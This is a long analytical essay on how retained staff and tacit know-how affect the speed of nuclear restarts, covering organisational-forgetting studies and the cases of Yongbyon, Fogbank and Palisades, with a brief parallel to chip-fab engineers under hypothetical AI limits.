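# Retained staff and tacit know-how in nuclear restarts, and the parallel with chip-fab engineers

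## What a nuclear restart needs and who holds the know-how

A nuclear restart happens when a state resumes work at a plant that it had stopped or limited, usually under an agreement with other states. North Korea shut down its reactor and its plutonium plant at Yongbyon in 1994 under a deal with the United States, and restarted them after the deal collapsed at the end of 2002. Iran cut back its uranium enrichment under the 2015 nuclear agreement and began to exceed the agreed limits in 2019, a year after the United States left. In both countries, the people who had run the plants still had their jobs when leaders decided to resume. They were a retained workforce, meaning the operators, engineers, machinists and managers whom a state keeps employed or on call while their plant stands idle or runs below capacity.

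How much the speed of the restart depended on those people matters for more than nuclear treaties. If governments ever agree to hold back artificial intelligence by limiting the factories that make advanced chips (fabs), the engineers who run those factories will be in a similar position, with skills that a count of machines doesn't include.

### Two routes to bomb material

A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and each comes out of its own industry.

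To make plutonium, workers at a fuel plant first turn uranium into fuel. Reactor operators then run the reactor for months or years while a small part of the uranium becomes plutonium. Fuel handlers unload the used fuel, which is intensely radioactive, and leave it to cool. After that, process chemists control reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from the rest of the used fuel. Because nobody can stand near the material, operators work from behind thick shielding with remote tools. The chemistry has been in textbooks for decades, but maintenance crews learn on the job what to do when a line blocks in a space no one can enter.

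The uranium route does not use a reactor. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. Chemists at a conversion plant turn refined uranium into a gas. Operators then feed the gas through a cascade of many linked centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that each raise the share a little. More of the skill on this route belongs to machinists who cut parts to fine tolerances, assemblers, and crews who replace machines that fail. Both routes also need engineers who remember why the plant no longer matches its drawings, and managers who can find parts and fill shifts. Weapons designers, whose work turns the finished material into a bomb, are a separate and much smaller group.

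### Knowledge on paper and knowledge in people

The idea that such people know more than their manuals contain goes back to Michael Polanyi (1891–1976), a chemist who had emigrated to Britain. Delaney (1998), in *Knowledge, tacit*, an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces the term "tacit knowledge" to Polanyi, who argued that science could never be fully written down because we know more than we can tell. Polanyi's argument also had a political purpose. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, by Dennis, recounts that he feared state planning of research, and the claim that scientists' knowledge was too personal for any state to own gave him a good argument for leaving them alone.

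The Edinburgh sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) applied the idea to nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. MacKenzie (1996) reprinted the fullest text of the article in *Knowing Machines*. They define explicit knowledge as information or instructions that people can put into words or symbols, and can therefore store, copy and send by impersonal means such as documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge is what nobody has put fully into words, and perhaps nobody could, so documents alone cannot pass it on. Their everyday example is riding a bicycle, which most people can do but hardly anyone can explain, and which parents teach by running alongside.

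In the 1930s, Dennis notes, physicists who wanted to build a cyclotron, the early atom-smashing machine, often failed until they hired someone who had built one at Berkeley, although the Berkeley group had published many papers about it. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) follows a measurement that Russian scientists had made about twenty years before Western laboratories managed to repeat it in 1999. Collins attributes at least some of the delay to know-how that had not been passed on. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) describes the same problem early in Iran's centrifuge programme. Iran's engineers had the materials and plenty of written information, yet a significant number of machines destroyed themselves because of a small detail in how technicians handled the parts during assembly. Carrigan estimates that Iran probably lost some weeks of work,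 as well as the centrifuges, before it found the cause.

### The uninvention argument

MacKenzie and Spinardi wanted to test a commonplace, that nobody can uninvent nuclear weapons. Their case against it runs in steps:

1. Explicit knowledge that many people have copied and stored will not vanish, short of a social catastrophe.
2. Tacit knowledge lives in people. It passes between them through shared work, decays without practice, and dies out if its holders train no successors.
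3. Designing and making nuclear weapons takes tacit knowledge as well as explicit knowledge.
4. If design and production stopped for long enough (they suggest two generations), that skill might therefore disappear, whatever the archives still held.
5. Nobody can copy a lost skill, because no complete set of instructions for it exists. People would have to create it afresh, and there is no reason in principle to expect the second time to be easier than the first.

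The conclusion is that the world could, in a qualified sense, uninvent nuclear weapons. Anyone who wanted them back would have to do something closer to "reinvention" than to "simply copying".

Few people would dispute that books last and that unpractised skills decay. The argument depends most on its third step, and most of the article supports it. The first example is the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. In May 1942 its future director, Robert Oppenheimer, thought that about three experienced men and as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of the bomb. Less than three years after planning began, the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff, and much of their work was practical engineering that the physicists had expected to be easy.

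The Soviet case comes closer to a controlled test because the Soviet team set out to copy the American plutonium bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist who spied for Moscow, had handed over a detailed description of it. The work still took four years, slightly longer than the American project. When Yuli Khariton, who led the bomb design, asked for 70 people, officials wondered why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. He later said that the information from Fuchs "did not lessen substantially the volume of experimental work".

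Britain also had some of the people who had written the documents. More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and several of them wrote a working manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the American effort, but it saved them little of that work. In 1944, planners had imagined a research establishment of fewer than 400 people for reactors and weapons together. By the start of 1952, the programme had over 5,000 non-industrial staff, more than 1,000 of them on weapons. Copying the American design took five years, and the British ended up changing it.

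These durations are weaker evidence than they look, because both countries had to build the plants that make the material while working on the bomb. Mackenzie and Spinardi acknowledge in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper version of their argument, that producing plutonium in a war-devastated Soviet Union took a massive effort of its own. In Britain, other government bodies were slow to release skilled staff. The article itself draws no conclusion of the form "a bomb takes so many years". The size of the staffs and the kind of problem they spent their time on are better evidence.

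Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, was supplied with the material and still failed at first. It opened in September 1952, and its cleared staff could read everything that Los Alamos had written. Only a small minority of them had designed a weapon before, and bad relations between the laboratories made it difficult to work side by side. Livermore's first two tests, on 31 March and 11 April 1953, both fizzled, and none succeeded until March 1955. Livermore had chosen not to copy existing designs, so it is a less clear example of documents without skill than Dennis suggests. The laboratory's own history describes the first device as a new design and the laboratory as committed to new ideas, and even a skilled team may fail when it tries something new. As far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could establish, every other country's first test worked, which they concede is evidence against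 any strong version of their view.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the weapons laboratories, including designers and computing specialists. The designers said they learned their trade by apprenticeship. A newcomer with a good physics background took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One designer had tried to put the craft into a classified textbook but gave up because it was "too dynamic". Manufacturing also relied on judgement, because documentation was never exact enough to guarantee an identical product and workers had to learn to bridge the gaps. In the late 1980s Livermore's designers were still judging 150 to 200 queries a month, for each weapon system, about parts with a nick or a scratch. Some of the interviewees had an interest in stressing the need for judgement, because a ban on nuclear testing would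 have ended a practice they described as indispensable. MacKenzie and Spinardi answer that the minority in the laboratories who favoured a ban did not deny the role of judgement either.

Dennis, drawing partly on these interviews, wrote in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* in 2013 that it took roughly ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer, and that the United States had only 50 such people even at the height of the Cold War. Others tend to repeat these figures. The first matches the interviews, but the second needs correcting, because the interviewee who spoke of about fifty good designers meant the late 1980s and put the peak, around 1976, at eighty. Both numbers are small, but they cover only designers, and Dennis stresses that the people who machined the materials and assembled the weapons had indispensable skills of their own.

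### How much skill a machine can hold

Dennis also gives the best reason to think that the stock of tacit knowledge can change. PCR, the standard method for copying DNA, at first worked only in laboratories that had a technician with "golden hands". Manufacturers later standardised it, and a laboratory now buys a machine and trains its staff to use it. Similarly, a physicist in the 1930s needed one of the inventor's students to build a particle accelerator, but today a company can order one for industrial use. Over time, skill moves from people into equipment, and people need only the smaller skill of running the equipment.

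During the 1980s Iraq bought furnaces, presses, precision instruments and software from Western companies, and it had money, electricity and a fairly large technical workforce. Yet by 1991, after about fifteen years of work, it had neither enough material for one bomb nor a settled design. Part of the delay was due to an Israeli air raid in 1981, which disabled the reactor that Iraq may have meant to use to make plutonium. MacKenzie and Spinardi put more emphasis on what one assessment called a "lack of skilled personnel". Buying equipment left the Iraqis with less to learn, but still a good deal.

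MacKenzie and Spinardi qualify their own conclusion by noting that later programmes know the task is possible, which spares them false trails, and that useful skill can come from civilian nuclear power or conventional munitions work. They add that a crude weapon might need less skill than the sophisticated ones their interviewees had designed. Some people argue that a small new team can manage without inherited know-how, citing the experiment retold in Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*. Dennis calls missing skill a "show slower" because it rarely stops a determined state but makes early failures more likely, raises the cost and adds time.

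### From first build to restart

Nearly all of this evidence concerns people doing something for the first time. The Soviet, British and Iraqi teams had no plant of their own to return to and no colleagues who had run one. A freeze, by contrast, is an agreed stop that leaves the plant standing. When a plant restarts after a few years' freeze, the machines are still there, the crew has operated them before, and much of the tacit knowledge concerns the quirks of that one site. The uninvention argument applies only after a gap of about two generations in which no successors are trained. Freezes in real agreements have lasted years, and the staff have stayed.

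The history of first builds shows how far a lack of skill sets a program back, and a state whose workforce had scattered would face roughly the same setback. It doesn't directly measure how quickly a workforce that stayed could resume. A weapons designer takes ten years to train, but a reactor operator or a centrifuge mechanic may need far less. Even so, a scattered workforce would be hard to replace with foreign recruits. Carrigan found that states that build nuclear weapons, or come close, almost never recruit foreigners for any significant part of the work. They train their own citizens, often sending the first generation abroad.

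A restart also needs more than skill. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats a weapons complex as a large system of materials, competencies, institutions and shared meanings, and lists the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling it. For a single plant, the list can be shortened to four things: people who can run it, a plant in working order, material to feed it, and a political decision to go ahead. Production can't start until the slowest of these is ready.

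Restart time, in the sense that matters for an agreement, runs from the decision to resume until the plant produces at a stated rate. The decision therefore starts the clock, though leaders can also draw it out by reopening one building and leaving another shut as a bargaining counter. If the other preparations can go on side by side, then

restart time = the longest of (time to ready the people, time to ready the plant, time to ready the material).

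As an invented example, suppose a crew needs one month to get back into practice, repairs take six months and fresh fuel takes three. If all three happen at the same time, the plant restarts after six months. If the state had dismissed the operators and new ones needed five months of training, the date would not change, because the repairs would still take longer. But if it had also dismissed the maintenance crew, and repairs without them took a year, the restart would slip by six months. From outside, the delay would look like an equipment problem, though the cause would be missing staff. However, if new operators can learn only on a running plant, their training starts when the repairs end, and the two times add up.

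A quick restart therefore proves that none of the four was slow, but not that the retained staff made it quick, since a plant in perfect order with an easily trained new crew would have restarted just as fast. Crediting the retained staff requires showing that without them staffing would have become the slowest item, or that repairs or the supply of material would have taken longer.

A freeze can lengthen the time needed to restore plant and material, because inspectors can seal a building and an agreement can send fuel or enriched uranium abroad. The crews meanwhile stay employed, so the time needed to get staff ready stays short for as long as their skills last. That depends on how fast idle organisations lose know-how, which economists have measured in other industries.

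## How fast know-how fades when work stops, and what preserves it

Economists measured how factories learn long before they measured how factories forget. In 1936 T. P. Wright, an American aircraft engineer, reported that the labour needed to build a plane fell by about 20 per cent each time a factory doubled the number it had built so far. A learning curve of Wright's kind gives a plane from ten years ago the same weight as one from last month, which can't be right if the people who built the old planes have left or lost practice. In 1990 Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple, who were studying American shipyards, introduced a model that lets old experience fade. It became the standard way to estimate organisational forgetting, the measured loss of productive skill when an organisation stops or slows its work:

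know-how this month = (retention rate × know-how last month) + new practice

Economists cannot observe know-how directly, so they infer it from labour hours. They model each month's stock of know-how as what survives of the previous month's stock plus the previous month's output, which assumes that people learn only by producing. The share that survives is the retention rate. They also assume that each doubling of the stock cuts the hours needed to build one ship or plane by a fixed percentage, and then find the retention rate that best fits the hours a firm recorded. A rate of 0.97 means that 3 per cent of know-how is lost every month, whether because people resign, are laid off, or stay and get rusty.

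In a hypothetical plant with a monthly retention rate of 0.97, know-how has levelled off at 100 units because normal work restores the three units that fade each month. If a freeze stops all practice, nothing replaces the loss, but staff who can still practise at half the normal level restore 1.5 units a month.

| Months since the stop | Know-how left with no practice | Know-how left with practice at half the normal level |
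|---|---|---|
| 12 | 69% | 85% |
| 48 | 23% | 62% |
| 96 | 5% | 53% |

The right-hand column never falls below 50 per cent, because at that point the monthly loss has shrunk to 1.5 units, exactly what practice restores. The amount of practice sets the floor, and the retention rate sets how quickly the plant's know-how falls to it. Keeping the crews in practice makes a modest difference after a one-year freeze and a tenfold difference after eight years.

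### What shipyards and an airliner showed

How seriously to take these numbers depends on the retention rate, and estimates of it vary widely. Argote, Beckman and Epple studied the American yards that built Liberty ships, a standard cargo ship, in large numbers during the Second World War. They estimated that know-how faded by 15 to 25 per cent a month, which would leave a yard with 3 to 14 per cent of it after a year without work. If nuclear know-how faded as quickly, a state would lose most of it in a freeze of just one year.

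Peter Thompson used original records in the US National Archives and found reasons to doubt earlier estimates of how fast the Liberty shipyards gained and lost know-how. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson 2001) showed that estimates of how fast the yards learned change once the analysis includes their investment in equipment, and that part of their gain in speed came at the expense of the ships' quality. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson 2007) controlled for the mix of ships each yard was building and found rates of forgetting "much smaller than previously reported", which "may well be zero". César Hidalgo, who studies how economies gain and lose know-how, instead gives Thompson's estimate as a loss of 3 to 6 per cent a month in the *Financial Times* article *How economies forget*. Hidalgo converts this to 40 to 50 per cent a year, although 3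 per cent a month compounds to only 31 per cent.

The most detailed evidence on the other side comes from the Lockheed L-1011 TriStar, a wide-bodied airliner. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* uses Lockheed's own figures for the labour that went into almost every one of the 250 planes it built between 1970 and 1984. Demand was so erratic that output swung between 4 and 42 planes a year. These swings make the case useful, because on a steady production line fast learning with some forgetting looks the same as slower learning with none. Up to plane 112, labour hours per plane fell much as Wright would have predicted, to 226,000, about a sixth of what the first plane took. They then rose, peaking again at plane 181 in March 1980, just when Lockheed was building quickly again.

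Benkard attributes the loss of know-how first to layoffs. When orders fall, an aircraft maker lets workers go, and when orders recover it often can't get the same people back and has to train new ones. Lockheed's union agreement multiplied the effect by letting senior workers move up into vacant jobs, or take over junior workers' jobs during a layoff. A single opening could shift as many as ten people into work that was new to them. Adding a retention rate to the learning model cut the variation it left unexplained by more than three-quarters. The best estimate was that 96 per cent of experience carried over from each month to the next, which leaves 61 per cent after a year. By Benkard's formula, the first plane after a year's stop would take a little over a third more labour than the last one before it.

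Recent work counts most in this model, so the pace of work before a stop matters too. Benkard calculated that, for a single version of the plane, building 40 a year instead of 20 would have cut Lockheed's average labour per plane from about 374,000 hours to 325,000. A plant that a state freezes straight after a busy period therefore starts its idle years with more know-how, and so has more to lose.

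*Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) describes a study by Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, who think that much of what Benkard attributed to forgetting had other causes. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had been economists at McDonnell Douglas, Lockheed's rival, where they had seen assembly lines slowed by late parts, strikes, and airlines with grounded aircraft demanding spares that had to come off unfinished planes. A model that included these causes closely tracked the costs of the McDonnell Douglas MD-80 and left little for forgetting to explain. The role of forgetting also shrank for the L-1011, but that result is less secure because the three had no figures on missing parts and used a substitute. Benkard had already tested for the effect of a 1977 strike and found none. The disagreement is mostly about parts shortages, and it is hard to settle without Lockheed's records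 of them.

| Study | What the firms built | Loss per month | Left after 12 months | Left after 48 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argote, Beckman and Epple | Liberty ships | 15–25% | 3–14% | under 1% |
| Thompson, as Hidalgo reports the estimate | Liberty ships | 3–6% | 48–69% | 5–23% |
| Benkard | L-1011 airliner | 4% | 61% | 14% |

The last column is extrapolated, because none of these firms stopped work for four years. Thompson writes that the rate of loss "may well be zero", in which case both right-hand columns would be 100 per cent.

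Kleiner and his colleagues also studied costs around strikes, when supervisors and managers fill in for assembly workers. Costs rose slightly and soon returned to their usual level. A freeze is more like a strike than like Lockheed's layoffs, because the same people return to the same plant. But a strike lasts weeks or months, and North Korea's freeze lasted eight years.

A reactor is also not much like an aircraft factory. Benkard points out that forgetting had been documented in only three industries (aircraft, ships and service franchises), all of them labour-intensive and with high staff turnover. In chemical processing, by contrast, engineers learn mainly by studying the output and making small changes to the process. Reprocessing is a chemical process, and much of what its engineers have learned may survive in settings and equipment that a freeze doesn't affect. Centrifuge manufacture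 relies on machinists and assemblers, so it seems closer to Lockheed's aircraft production. If that comparison holds, a state that stopped making centrifuges and let its workshops disperse would lose more know-how than one that stopped running them.

### What the model leaves out

In the equation, know-how declines smoothly and only production adds to it. The equation has no term for workers who return, yet a machinist who comes back after two years at another firm still has most of his skill. Written records don't fade by 3 per cent a month either, though they may have been incomplete from the start.

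The age of the staff causes an error in the opposite direction. A crew that stays on the payroll may lose little know-how for ten years and then a great deal in three, as a generation retires. *Do Projects Learn Across Space and Time?* (2026), a study of learning from one Olympic Games to the next, draws on earlier research to list retirement, turnover and the reshuffling of teams among the causes of memory loss in organisations between projects.

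The model also assumes that people relearn a job at the same rate as they first learned it. In the invented plant above, a crew that returned after four idle years with 23 per cent of its know-how would need about 14 months of normal work to reach 50 per cent. People usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, so 14 months is probably an overestimate.

Individual forgetting is easier to study in a laboratory. In Charles Bailey's 1989 experiment, *Forgetting and the Learning Curve*, paid participants assembled and dismantled a mechanical apparatus for four to eight hours, then returned up to 114 days later to do it again. Of the 35 participants, 31 produced usable results. How much they had learned and how long they had been away together explained 71 per cent of the variation in how much they forgot. How quickly they first learned the task did not predict how quickly they relearned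 it. Participants were also poor judges of what they still remembered.

Bailey's review of earlier psychological research found that skills of continuous control, such as riding a bicycle, may hardly fade at all, while step-by-step procedures fade considerably. Riding a bicycle is also MacKenzie and Spinardi's everyday example of tacit knowledge. So the skills that documents convey worst may be the ones people keep longest, and a good manual can restore the steps they forget. A few hours on laboratory apparatus differ greatly from ten years in a control room, but the finding suggests that a retained crew with its manuals is much better placed than either the crew or the manuals alone.

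### When the people had gone

The best-known case of a nuclear programme that lost its staff involves a classified material code-named Fogbank, used in the W76 warhead for submarine-launched missiles. The United States made Fogbank in the 1980s and then stopped. When the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the warheads, began to refurbish the W76, it needed Fogbank again and struggled to make it. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the first refurbished warhead had slipped from September 2007 to September 2008 and that NNSA had spent $69 million on problems with Fogbank production.

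According to GAO, NNSA "had kept few records of the process" and almost all of the expert staff had retired or left. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington policy group, quotes that finding in a Q&A, along with a reply that defends NNSA. According to the reply, the agency never lost the knowledge of how to make the material, but the departure of the people who had built the original production line made it harder to build a new one.

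Other observers blame management. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that GAO's report shows a badly run programme, not a shortage of expertise. GAO itself had found that NNSA planned for the Fogbank risk but failed to carry out the plan. The Arms Control Association cites an unrealistic timetable, disagreements over safety procedures and weak oversight. There was also some confusion over which part was to blame. Lewis (2009), in *Revisiting the W76-1 SLEP*, complained that a newspaper had used a minor delay in the warhead's arming and fuzing system to revive worries about Fogbank that NNSA had already resolved.

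Poor management and missing staff are related explanations, because managers set an unrealistic timetable when they don't know how hard a job is, and the people who could have warned them had retired. Still, missing staff account for at most one year and $69 million of this overrun, and probably less. The one-year delay is also measured against a schedule that already allowed time to build a new production line, so it doesn't show how long the skill took to recover.

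Staff at Los Alamos later published an account explaining that the original process had depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients. The modern plant cleaned the ingredient more thoroughly, which removed the impurity. Nobody had known that it mattered, including the people who made Fogbank the first time, so retaining them would not have been enough to preserve this piece of know-how. Keeping the line running would have given a better chance of preserving the process, since workers would have noticed the product change when the ingredient did.

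Production of plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons, stopped for longer. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made them in large numbers until 1989, when production halted after an FBI raid over environmental violations. Los Alamos, which had plutonium specialists and a working laboratory, took on the job at a much smaller scale and delivered its first pit for the stockpile in 2007. It made about thirty, stopped, and did not complete another for the stockpile until 2024.

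Those eighteen years don't measure how long it takes to recover a skill, because the United States was in no hurry for new pits during much of that time, with the Cold War over, and Los Alamos had to fit a production line into a building meant for research. Money and construction dominate the present effort too. In 2023 GAO found at least $18 billion of likely costs in the plan to make 80 pits a year, and reported that NNSA had no complete schedule for it. Staff losses do seem to have prolonged one interruption. In 2013 the director of Los Alamos paused work in the plutonium building because of safety concerns, at a time when most of the laboratory's few specialists in preventing accidental chain reactions had left. The work took years to return to its former level. When such specialists have to approve other people's work, losing a few of them can hold up everyone else.

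### A reactor brought back from closure

Palisades, a power reactor on the shore of Lake Michigan, is a closer match to a restart after a freeze, because the plant was still standing and some of its staff were still there. Entergy shut it down in May 2022 and sold it to Holtec, which planned to dismantle it but soon decided to try to reopen it. About 220 of the plant's roughly 600 workers had stayed on after the closure, and Holtec rebuilt the workforce to about its old size, partly by hiring former employees.

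Rehired operators could not run the reactor immediately. A plant in decommissioning does not need licensed reactor operators, so former licence holders first had to train again in the classroom and on a simulator, a replica of the control room, and satisfy the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the US safety regulator. This took many months, but the engineers could work on the plant while the operators trained.

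The equipment work was slower. Inspections in 2024 found signs of corrosion cracking in more than a thousand steam generator tubes. Holtec had to repair them and get the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to approve its repair method. In August 2025 the commission returned Palisades to operating status, the first time it had done so for a reactor in decommissioning, and new fuel arrived that autumn. Holtec had aimed to generate power by the end of 2025, but repairs and testing ran past that date.

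Staffing was not the slowest part of the Palisades restart, perhaps partly because more than a third of the workers had never left. They knew the building and could show newcomers around it. How long the delay would have been without them is unknown.

When the last factory making Polaroid instant film, in the Netherlands, was about to close in 2008, the entrepreneur Florian Kaps bought it and kept a few experienced staff, but this was not enough to restore production quickly. Hidalgo notes in the *Financial Times* that the new company needed years to make good colour film again, even with the original machines, and attributes this to lost know-how. Materials were at least as much of a problem. Suppliers had stopped making some of the chemicals, so the crew had to develop a new film with what it could still buy.

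### Keeping skill alive in an idle plant

The most direct way to keep know-how is to keep employing the people who have it. Benkard suspects that a firm can influence how much know-how it retains, and suggests that avoiding layoffs may be profitable even when there isn't enough work, or failing that, planning how to rehire the same workers. A government with a frozen plant has a stronger motive than an airliner manufacturer to keep its staff, because it doesn't need the plant to earn anything in the meantime. But wages only stop people from leaving, and whether they keep their skills depends on the work they do each day.

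Maintenance is the most natural work for retained staff. A crew that turns pumps, frees seized valves and corrects drifting instruments keeps its knowledge of how the building behaves. North Korean crews kept doing this kind of work at Yongbyon during the freeze. Maintenance also keeps the equipment fit to restart, but it gives operators little practice in running a reactor at power and none in handling freshly dissolved fuel.

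A simulator can fill part of that gap. It suits procedural skills, which Bailey's review suggests are the most likely to fade, and it lets managers test people who may misremember. But its designers can only include the faults they know about, so simulator training alone would not have prepared an operator for the Fogbank impurity.

Side projects keep staff on related work, and Benkard's figures give some idea of how much know-how that preserves. In 1978 Lockheed started building a shorter version of the L-1011 in the same factories, with two fewer doors and a different cargo hold. Only about 70 per cent of the experience from the existing model carried over, and the first of the new planes needed about 25 per cent more labour than another plane of the old type would have. Benkard regards 70 per cent as the upper limit for transfer between two entirely different aircraft. By that standard,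 a centrifuge machinist who spent a freeze making precision parts for another industry would lose some of his feel for the particular machine but keep his general skill, which would leave him well ahead of someone who had never cut metal.

None of this helps once the staff retire, unless they have trained successors. kingcnut's blog essay *The Organisational Forgetting Curve* mentions the Ise Shrine in Japan, which builders rebuild every 20 years, partly to pass their techniques from one generation to the next. A carpenter can work on one rebuilding as a young man and direct the next. Apprentices in a frozen plant can learn maintenance from colleagues and procedures from the simulator, but they will never have seen the plant run. The longer a freeze lasts, the larger the apprentices' share of the crew becomes, even if the size of the crew stays the same.

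## North Korea: the staff who stayed at Yongbyon

After an eight-year freeze, North Korea's operators had their reactor running again within three months of the announcement that it would restart. At the rate of forgetting Benkard estimated for Lockheed, a crew that did nothing for those eight years would have kept about 2 per cent of its know-how. The operators had continued some kinds of work during the freeze and stopped others, and different parts of the site recovered at very different speeds.

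### Eight years of upkeep

Alvarez, a US Energy Department official, visited Yongbyon in November 1994 with the first American delegation to go there (Alvarez 2003). He reported that several hundred scientists, engineers and nuclear workers lived in apartment blocks near their laboratories. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *North Korea* (2004), North Korean officials told visiting Senate aides ten years later that about 1,000 scientists and technicians lived and worked at the site, along with several thousand people who provided services and grew food. The first figure is a visitor's impression and the second is an official's round number, so they don't show that the workforce grew, but it clearly hadn't scattered. It is unknown how many of the 1994 crew were still working in 2003. Li Sang Gun, who directed the reprocessing plant, was already in his sixties when the freeze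 began.

Under the 1994 Agreed Framework, North Korea stopped work at a small reactor, a fuel plant, the reprocessing plant and two larger reactors that it was still building. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, stayed on site to check. *North Korean Nuclear Facilities After the Agreed Framework* (Braun, Hecker and colleagues, 2016) draws on yearly visits from 2004 to 2010 by a Stanford University group that included Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos. Yongbyon's director, Ri Hong Sop, told the group that his staff had maintained the small reactor throughout the freeze. Alvarez had assumed that they couldn't, because repairs would have broken the agreement, but Ri's account fits the quick restart better.

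The larger of the two unfinished reactors, at Taechon, was further from completion. Ri said the smaller one, at nearby Yongbyon, had been within a year of completion in 1994, but nobody maintained it. By 2004 its concrete had cracked and its steel had corroded, and by 2010 workers were tearing it down. A half-built shell open to the weather decays faster than a finished reactor, so the difference in their condition can't be attributed to upkeep alone. Yongbyon had kept its workforce, and the staff's skills were not the main obstacle to resuming construction. In 2005 Ri said that his workers were ready to resume building, but a year later he blamed factories elsewhere in the country, which had apparently lost the ability to make the parts and had to recover it.

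The freeze also gave the staff new work with radioactive material. In 1994 they had unloaded about 8,000 used fuel rods into a pool, where the metal casings began to corrode. Alvarez saw rods lying untidily in their baskets, a clogged, broken filter, and a man at the reactor door checking visitors' shoes with a Geiger counter that didn't work. American contractors brought equipment to make the fuel safe, and North Korea supplied the labour. The teams cleaned the rods underwater with remote tools and sealed them in 400 steel canisters, about 20 to each. Alvarez says they finished by October 1997, while Hecker gives June 2000, which may include clearing up broken rods and debris.

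American teams kept returning to repair leaking canisters, which let them watch the North Koreans work. Wolfsthal (2003) reported in *Getting Back to Go* that the technicians had never used one of the four canning stations efficiently but could cut corners and speed up when they had a reason to.

Outside the freeze, Yongbyon staff also occasionally ran a small Soviet-built research reactor to make medical isotopes, and North Korean specialists elsewhere were learning to enrich uranium. Some of those specialists trained at the Pakistani laboratory of A. Q. Khan, who sold centrifuge technology abroad. The Yongbyon staff got no practice on the two modern power reactors that an American-led consortium had agreed to build in return for the freeze. Ri said his people had taken no part in that project.

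### The restart of 2002 to 2003

North Korea announced on 12 December 2002 that it was restarting the frozen plants. Kerr's *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities* follows the next few weeks almost day by day. The main source for the later steps is what Yongbyon's managers told Hecker.

| Date | Task | What held it up |
|---|---|---|
| 22–24 December 2002 | Cut the inspectors' seals and disable cameras | Nothing |
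| Late December to February | Load the reactor with about 8,000 fresh fuel rods | Nothing known, as the rods had been in store since before 1994 |
| February 2003 | Start the reactor | Nothing known |
| Mid-January to June | Open the canisters and truck the old fuel to the reprocessing plant | Possibly equipment: some canisters leaked and two canning stations were in poor condition |
| Mid-January to June | Reprocess 50 tonnes of fuel | Equipment: the plant's daily capacity |
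| Three months in 2003 | Install cabinets for the last step, making metal | Equipment |
| 2003 to 2007 | Resume making fuel | Equipment: a corroded production line, and perhaps staff skill |

Sources disagree about when the reactor restarted, but operators probably loaded the fuel in January 2003 and started the reactor in February. Braun and colleagues give January as the restart date in one passage, but elsewhere say only that operators loaded the fuel that month. At the end of January, Wolfsthal still described the reactor as only partly loaded. Yongbyon's managers told Hecker that it restarted in February, and the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Restarts Reactor; IAEA Sends Resolution to UN* reports that US officials confirmed the restart on 27 February. A February start also fits what North Korea told the IAEA in December, that it would need one to two months.

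The reprocessing dates are less certain because they rest on the staff's word. Ri's team said they had worked around the clock in four six-hour shifts, at a capacity of 375 kilograms of uranium a day. At that rate 50 tonnes takes 133 days, and the period they gave, mid-January to the end of June, is about 165 days, so the plant would have run four-fifths of the time. But on 25 February the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, said the used fuel had not yet begun to move. If the crews had started in March, they would have had to average more than the plant's stated capacity to finish by the end of June. Either American satellites missed the first trucks or the work ended later than the staff claimed.

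Opening the canisters probably did not slow the technicians down much. Wolfsthal estimated that they would need one to six months to empty all 400. To keep pace with the reprocessing plant, they had to open only two or three a day, close to the slowest rate in his estimate.

No row in the table lists staff as the only cause, though outsiders can see a corroded pipe more easily than a shortage of skill. The fuel plant is the most likely case of such a shortage. During the freeze, corrosion ruined the buildings used for one stage of the chemistry, and the IAEA described the first attempt to rebuild that stage as quite primitive. Workers eventually built a new line in another building. Until then the reactor ran on rods they had made before 1994, which hid a four-year delay that would otherwise have stopped it.

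The crew's memory clearly mattered in running the reactor. During the 1980s the core had heated unevenly and rods had often failed, until engineers found ways to even out the heat. The chief engineer said that his team had taken this into account in 2003, and only one rod casing ruptured in the first year. By Ri's figures, the fuel had produced energy equal to about 660 days at full power when the crew unloaded it in March 2005, roughly 775 days after the restart. After being shut for eight years, the reactor ran at about 85 per cent of its capacity for the next two years.

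In an article for summer 2003, Alvarez still expected the reactor to return to operation slowly. He listed equipment checks, repairs, operator training and trial runs, and warned of long breakdowns. These expectations were reasonable, but the reactor had been running for months by the time the article appeared.

### What Hecker saw in January 2004

On 8 January 2004 Ri's staff took Hecker and four other Americans around the site. The reactor's control room was old-fashioned, but the dials showed full power. In the fuel building, the pool had a thin sheet of ice on it, and many canisters were open or missing. When Hecker worried that some were still closed, the staff let him choose one at random and opened it underwater to show him it was empty.

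Hecker looked through the shielded windows of the reprocessing plant, which had finished its work and was not running. He found it in good repair. Its engineers answered all his questions about the chemistry "very competently", and he told the Senate committee that they had the facility, equipment and expertise to do what they claimed. Their answers showed that they understood the process, but he had not seen them run it. They also showed him a glass jar with what they said was plutonium metal from the latest batch. Hecker would not confirm that it was plutonium, or that the plant had run at all in 2003, because he had no instruments to test either claim. He met nobody who could talk about weapon design.

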